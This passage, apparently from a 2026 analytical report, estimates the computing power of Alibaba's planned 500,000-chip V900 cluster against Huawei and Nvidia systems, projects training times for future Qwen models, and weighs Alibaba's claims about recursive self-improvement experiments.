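Huawei's newest designs include the Ascend 960 supernode, which joins up to 4,096 chips, four times as many as the 1,024 Alibaba plans per supernode. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes an even larger system that joins 15,488 chips and reaches 120 EFLOP/s (120,000 PFLOP/s). That is 7.7 PFLOP/s per chip, almost certainly in FP4. If the ratio of FP4 to 16-bit speed is the same as for Huawei's 950DT, each chip would reach about 2 PFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, twice the middle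 estimate for the V900.

Huawei's stated limits for a full network, 512,000 chips and up to a million, are similar to Alibaba's. Huawei may reach such sizes first because it makes far more chips, but the published evidence does not show a Huawei cluster close to that size today.

Sugon's Dawning 8000 is harder to compare because the speed of its 100,000 chips is unknown. If they were as fast as the 950DT, the machine would be equivalent to about 43,000 H100s.

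### Can more chips make up for weaker ones?

Chinese companies often argue that the performance of the whole system matters more than that of one chip. *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, a newsletter article by leonliao, argues that Huawei turns the gap between single chips into a systems engineering problem. Several weak chips can do the work of one strong chip if the links between them are fast enough.

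Commentators make the same case for T-Head. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) names Huawei and T-Head as the companies aiming at whole systems. It also reports that the latest chip from a Chinese rival, Iluvatar CoreX, beat Nvidia's H200 on selected metrics. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so even if that result held more generally, there would still be a large gap to the chips in Colossus 2.

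The argument is partly right. Larger supernodes and faster links reduce the time chips spend waiting, but they cannot raise a chip's peak speed. If all of Colossus 2's chips ran at 40% utilization, they would do as much useful arithmetic as 590,000 H100s at full speed. That is more than 500,000 V900s could do in the middle scenario, even if they never had to wait.

More chips can close that gap, but in the middle scenario, matching the current speed of Colossus 2 would take nearly 1.5 million V900s, about three times as many as in Alibaba's largest announced cluster.

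#### Electricity

Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. At that efficiency, a site would need about 420 MW to match the V900 cluster's computing power in the middle scenario, while the V900 cluster would need 500 to 1,000 MW. At Ulanqab's price of 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about RMB 0.2–1.5 billion a year, not counting cooling.

That is roughly 1% of the estimated price of the equipment. Electricity use is therefore a weak objection to the strategy in China, as long as Alibaba can get a large enough grid connection. The objection would be much stronger in the United States, where SpaceX installed its own gas turbines to power Colossus 2 quickly.

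#### Failures

About 200,000 of the chips in Colossus 2 have the same combined peak speed as 500,000 V900s in the middle scenario. At the per-chip failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a job on 200,000 chips would stop every 15 minutes, compared with every six minutes for one on 500,000. Nvidia's newer chips are larger and more complicated than the H100s used in that run, so they may fail more often, which would narrow the difference.

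The work is also harder to divide among more chips, because each gets a smaller share of the same batch of text. This is one reason half a million V900s would probably do less useful work in a single training run than 200,000 faster chips with equally good software and networks.

#### Network equipment

Linking AI chips can take a lot of equipment. Huawei's 384-chip supernode uses 6,912 optical modules to connect its AI chips and 192 ordinary processors across 16 racks, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. That is 18 modules per AI chip. Nvidia uses copper cables to join the 72 chips in one of its current racks.

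At Huawei's ratio of 18 modules per chip, 500,000 chips would need 9 million modules. Alibaba's newer modules each carry much more data, so its cluster would need about 3 million for the links inside supernodes, counting the modules at both ends of each link.

Forrester's conclusion that Huawei has turned a weakness into dominance seems too generous. The design does let every chip reach every other one directly, and Huawei's software can put a separate expert of a large model on each processor. But Huawei needed so many optics partly because it had to combine so many chips to reach the desired speed.

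#### The supply of chips

The strategy also assumes that China can make more chips than its competitors, but so far it makes fewer. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, and it makes fewer of them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply these two gaps to estimate that Huawei will produce about 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia.

In the longer study behind that article, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, as Chinese factories increase production. But Nvidia's lead in computing speed per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly three times to nine. Together, the 2028 figures put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply that year, it would reach only about 11%.

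Multiplying the 2026 figures in the same way gives a gap of about 200-fold, which is inconsistent with the 25-fold estimate. The two calculations probably differ in how they include stockpiled or imported parts. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but Huawei is far behind in both calculations.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that argues for keeping US export controls, goes further and claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. This looks exaggerated. With a 25-fold gap, a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to about half of Nvidia's output if that output stayed the same. A hundredfold increase would fall short only if Nvidia's own production also grew enormously.

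T-Head is less able than Huawei to pursue this strategy, because it is a smaller customer of the same kinds of factories. Alibaba could still build a cluster that is large for China by concentrating its chips at one site, but that would leave fewer chips for its other data centers. US companies, by contrast, are building several larger sites at once.

Extra chips make up for weaker ones better in inference than in training, because inference needs far less communication between chips. DeepSeek intends to use its 160,000 Huawei chips only for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they could get them, and to accept the extra cost of domestic chips when they could not.

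## What could the cluster do for the next Qwen models?

A full V900 cluster could in theory train a Qwen model with 10 trillion parameters in about 11 days, if each chip is as fast as an H100 and the run reaches 30% of peak speed. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters but has not said it will train any of them on such a cluster, and it may finish the first one before it has enough V900s. The cluster would probably help Qwen more by running many experiments at once and serving finished models to users.

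### From Qwen3.8-Max to Qwen 5

Alibaba opened a preview of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 11 November 2026 and made it generally available five days later, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as August's Qwen3.8-Max, but uses 71 billion of them for each token, down from 95 billion. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Qwen's own announcement, explains that Qwen4-Max has a new design, whereas Qwen3.8-Max was an enlarged version of the Qwen3.5 design.

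| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (largest open version) | Early 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 3.0% |
| Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 | No date | 5–10 trillion | not stated | not stated |

The range in the last row covers both series together. A ChinaTechNews.com subheading put Qwen 5 at 10 trillion parameters, but Alibaba did not say which series would be larger. On the day of the keynote, IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* reported only that work on both was "advancing steadily" (稳步推进).

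Alibaba argues that models still improve as they get larger, but Qwen4-Max improved on Qwen3.8-Max without being larger. It scored 52.69 on Work360, Alibaba's own test of professional tasks, up from 47.74, as Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) reported in *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线*. However, it came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks in Qwen's announcement. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 led on the other 12, so Alibaba has a reason to try a larger model as well.

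### Has Alibaba linked a model to the cluster?

Alibaba does not seem to have named any model that it will train on 500,000 V900s. Its September press release covers Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 in one section and the V900 cluster in another. The Paper also reported the two plans separately, and said only that the cluster is for training and running frontier models. In November, Eddie Wu told investors that V900 supernodes could train "ultra-large-scale" models but did not name one, according to the transcript published by 中财网.

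Wu did connect Qwen with T-Head's chips in general, saying on the same 19 November call that 千问已经在平头哥芯片上训练下一代模型, "Qwen is already training its next-generation model on T-Head chips", in the wording of 第一财经's *吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥上训练下一代模型* (2026). TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) notes that T-Head's chips are now used in both training and inference.

Wu's statement is unclear on three points. He spoke three days after the release of Qwen4-Max, so "next-generation" most likely means Qwen 4.5, but it could mean one of the smaller Qwen4 models that Alibaba still plans to release. He did not name the chip, which is probably the M890 because the V900 is not yet in mass production. He also did not say how much of the training runs on T-Head chips. It could be the whole process or only a late stage, which needs far fewer chips.

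Yicai Global adds that Wu expects Alibaba's chips to "fully support ultra-large-scale model training" by the first quarter of 2027, which implies that they do not yet do so. That is a quarter earlier than Wu's date for large-scale commercial use of V900 clusters, so either M890s will have to do much of this work at first, or Alibaba will use early V900s itself before it rents any out.

### What trained Qwen4-Max?

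Coverage of the Qwen4-Max launch does not name the training hardware, but Nvidia chips are the best guess. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026), published in August, describes the new design using a smaller model with the same main components as Qwen4-Max. The team measured the speed of its optimized code for one of those components on Nvidia GPUs and sped up training with a feature of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

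The timing also suggests that Alibaba did not train Qwen4 mainly on its own chips. Qwen4 was already in training on 22 September, when Alibaba had only just begun to install M890s at scale and staff said that supernodes were scarce. If Alibaba had trained its flagship on its own chips, Wu would also have had good reason to tell investors so in November. T-Head chips could still have done part of the work.

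### How long would a 10-trillion-parameter run take?

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of operations in a training run:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

To predict the next token, the chips do one multiplication and one addition with each active parameter. Calculating the corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, for a total of about six operations per active parameter.

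Suppose a model has 10 trillion parameters, uses 4% of them (400 billion) for each token, and trains on 60 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 1.44 × 10^26 operations

In the middle scenario for the V900's speed, the full cluster has a peak of 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At 30% utilization, it would do 1.5 × 10^20 useful operations per second and finish the run in 960,000 seconds, or 11 days. The same run would take 22 days in the low scenario and 6 days in the high scenario.

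The 4% and the 60 trillion tokens are assumptions, because Alibaba has published neither figure for these models. The 4% comes from Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, though Qwen4-Max is already down to 3%. The last well-documented figure for training text is about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, which *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) repeats. ByteDance estimated nearly 200 trillion for leading foreign laboratories. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the V900 at 1 PFLOP/s.

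| Change | Operations | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 × 10^26 | 11 days |
| 3% of parameters active | 1.08 × 10^26 | 8 days |
| 5 trillion parameters, 3% active | 0.54 × 10^26 | 4 days |
| 36 trillion tokens | 0.86 × 10^26 | 7 days |
| 200 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^26 | 37 days |
| 15% utilization | 1.44 × 10^26 | 22 days |
| 45% utilization | 1.44 × 10^26 | 7 days |
| 100,000 chips | 1.44 × 10^26 | 56 days |

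The low utilization figure is close to what Meituan seems to have achieved in its run on Chinese chips, and the high one is what Meta measured on 98,000 H100s. If the training run used 200 trillion tokens and utilization were also only 15%, the full cluster would need 74 days.

The formula leaves out the arithmetic for relating distant parts of a text to each other and any time lost to failures. If failures took up a fifth of the time, 11 days would become 14. It would also be hard to reach 30% utilization with the full cluster in a single run, because the steps would be so short. Using 100,000 chips for eight weeks is more realistic and would leave 400,000 for other work.

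By the same formula, Qwen4-Max needed about 1.5 × 10^25 operations if it trained on as much text as Qwen3. The full cluster could repeat that run in just over a day. The 10-trillion-parameter model would take more than nine times as much computing as Qwen4-Max.

### Could better designs reduce the need for chips?

The Qwen Team's August paper shows how quickly the arithmetic needed for training can fall. Its test model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 125 billion parameters and uses 6 billion per token. Before any post-training, it beat the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on eight of 14 benchmarks and was at most 2.6 points behind on the others. It used about a third as many active parameters and a third as many training tokens, so its training took about a ninth of the operations.

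Several design changes contributed. In three of every four layers, the model compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. The fourth layer still uses the earlier text itself, but after a late stage of training it processes only the blocks that seem most relevant. The model also keeps lookup tables totaling 51 billion parameters in the server's ordinary memory, so they take up no space on the AI chips.

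It is uncertain how much of this saving would carry over to a model 80 times as large. Better text, rather than the new design, may also partly explain why training on fewer tokens worked. But even a saving of one half would help a training run as much as doubling the number of chips. Alibaba seems to want both efficiency and scale. It kept Qwen4-Max at 2.4 trillion parameters while making it more efficient, and still plans to go to 5 trillion or more.

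According to the paper, the best batch size is also larger with the new design and Muon, a new method of applying corrections. This helps very large clusters because larger batches give each chip more to do between exchanges. The Qwen Team also tried starting with small batches and enlarging them later, as Meta did with Llama 3, but the result was no better and the run took 18.8% more steps. A future Qwen run could therefore use all of its chips from the beginning.

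### Which chips could train Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5?

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max about three months apart. If it keeps roughly that pace, Qwen 4.5 could appear in the first half of 2027, though one interval is weak evidence and a model at least twice as large may well take longer. V900 clusters are due to enter commercial use only in the second quarter, so Alibaba would have to do most of the training for a first-half release on other chips.

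Alibaba already has enough chips to train a model at the lower end of the planned range. All figures in the table are based on 60 trillion training tokens and 30% utilization. The smaller model has 150 billion active parameters and the larger one has 400 billion.

| Chips | 5 trillion parameters | 10 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 M890s | 69 days | 185 days |
| Nvidia H20s at Zhangbei | 65 days | 174 days |
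| 100,000 V900s | 21 days | 56 days |
| 500,000 V900s | 4 days | 11 days |

The first row assumes that Alibaba has installed 100,000 M890s on one network, which it has not confirmed. The second uses Epoch AI's estimate of about 32,000 H100-equivalents for the site in Zhangbei and assumes all the chips there can work on one job. Alibaba may have faster Nvidia chips elsewhere, but the November export rule makes it harder to rent more of them abroad.

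Large training runs often take two months, but six months is a long time when Alibaba has replaced a flagship model after only three months. A model with 10 trillion parameters would therefore benefit much more from V900s than one with 5 trillion.

Memory is another reason to wait for the V900. A copy of the larger model in training fits in one V900 supernode but would fill 18 M890 supernodes of 64 chips each, and much of its internal traffic would have to cross the slower network between them.

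Qwen 5 is thus a better candidate for the V900 than Qwen 4.5, but it would not need the full cluster. T-Head could plausibly deliver 100,000 V900s during 2027, but 500,000 are unlikely to be in one place before 2028. Wu told Global Times that new capacity would make the pace of model development "more controllable", which suggests that Alibaba currently has to wait for enough chips before it can start a large run.

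### What else would use the chips?

#### Experiments

Before a large training run, researchers test ideas on small models. In one comparison, the Qwen Team trained three models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 480 billion tokens each. By the formula above, each took about 8.6 × 10^21 operations. One V900 supernode could do that in about eight hours at 30% utilization. With 488 supernodes, Alibaba could run about 1,500 such tests a day.

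Researchers would not have that many good ideas every day, so they would use some of the capacity for larger tests, which are often more informative. The Qwen Team found that one simplification hardly affected results early in training but made the model worse as training continued. Another change, which removed information about each token's position from some layers, looked harmless until after post-training, when the model more often failed to stop writing.

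#### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating text, which suits separate supernodes. Alibaba said in its September press release that its cloud platform post-trained a Qwen model in five days. It did not give the number of chips, so the claim is little help in estimating how much computing this stage needs.

Models can also write training text for their successors. Suppose Alibaba wanted Qwen4-Max to write a tenth of the 60 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so 6 trillion tokens would take 8.5 × 10^23 operations. A tenth of the V900 cluster could do this in two days, even at 10% utilization.

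More capacity for this could also make Alibaba less dependent on text from other companies' models. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The US government has made a similar accusation, and Beijing calls it groundless, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

#### Users

Serving users could take up the whole cluster. At 30% utilization, 500,000 V900s could process about 16 trillion tokens a day with the 10-trillion-parameter model. Tencent says its AI agent WorkBuddy alone handles 100 trillion tokens a day. The figures are not directly comparable, because many of WorkBuddy's tokens are probably repeated inputs that need little new arithmetic, and Tencent's latest models are much smaller. Still, they show that demand for a popular product can exceed what half a million chips could serve with a very large model.

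Annualized revenue from Alibaba's model and application services had passed RMB 16 billion by August, according to *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of that month's investor call, and the company was aiming for RMB 30 billion by the end of the year. As long as chips are scarce, every supernode Alibaba uses for research is one it can't rent out or use to serve paying customers.

More efficient models ease this conflict. Qwen4-Max uses 25% fewer active parameters than its predecessor and, on Work360, about 24–35% fewer tokens for the same performance. Together, these savings cut the arithmetic per task by roughly 43–51%, so the same chips can handle almost twice as many tasks. A model with 400 billion active parameters would add several times more arithmetic per task than these savings remove. Alibaba may therefore use its largest models mainly for difficult tasks and for training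 smaller models.

### Recursive self-improvement

Beyond frontier training in general, Alibaba's clearest stated purpose for the new cluster design is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI model helps build a better version of itself, which then helps build the next. According to IT168, Wu Jiesheng of Alibaba Cloud said the coming generation of supernodes and the 500,000-chip network would speed up the large-scale use of RSI.

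In his keynote, Eddie Wu described a model that finds its own weaknesses, runs experiments and generates training data with little human involvement. He called the progress so far "meaningful". Alibaba supports that claim with one long experiment and a few shorter ones.

In the long experiment, Qwen3.8-Max worked on improving itself for more than a month with "zero participation" by humans, according to IT168. It set up training runs, prepared data, designed tests and looked for faults, and completed 33 "effective" rounds. A new version then scored 45, up from 40, on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

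That is a considerable improvement, but it is unclear how much of it came from the model's own work. IT168 and Alibaba's press release also credit other post-training techniques. Neither mentions how many rounds failed, how many chips the experiment used, or what human engineers achieved with the same resources. Without a comparison to human engineers, we can't conclude from the five points that the model is better at this work than Alibaba's staff.

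In another experiment, more directly relevant to the V900, Alibaba had Qwen3.8 adapt the software that runs a smaller Qwen model to a new, unfamiliar T-Head GPU. Each copy of the smaller model could then process 96% more tokens per second. A model that writes fast code for a new chip could help T-Head's software catch up sooner. However, nearly doubling the speed is easier when the first version is slow, and IT168 does not describe the starting point. It does not name the GPU either, so the test may have used an M890 or an early V900.

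Qwen3.8 also designed a bus module, a circuit that carries data between parts of a chip. It used chip-design software more than 10,000 times over more than 60 hours, reducing the module's area by 42% and its power use by 59.5%. A bus module is only a small part of an AI chip, so savings of this size would not apply to a whole processor. The V900's design is too far along to benefit much, but T-Head could use the method for later chips.

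Alibaba made similar claims for Qwen4-Max in November. 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026) reports that the model improved the systems it runs on. It cut the cost of labeling data with models by 10% and found the best schedule for a type of background computing job more than 14 times as fast as before.

These results are good evidence that Qwen models can automate parts of AI research and engineering, but weaker evidence that each improved model is better at making the next improvement. Alibaba has not reported whether the later rounds of its long experiment brought larger gains than the earlier ones, or whether the new version of Qwen3.8-Max does research faster than the old one.

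Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for slower model development. Wu responded in his keynote by repeating his view that "the more capable AI becomes, the more powerful humanity will be".

If models take over more of the research, the supply of chips will limit progress more than the number of staff. Qwen3.8-Max completed about one effective round a day, while the full cluster could run 1,500 small experiments in that time. But the Qwen Team's results show that small experiments can mislead, so an automated researcher would also have to test its best ideas in long runs. One test using a tenth of the operations of the 10-trillion-parameter run would occupy all 500,000 chips for more than a day.
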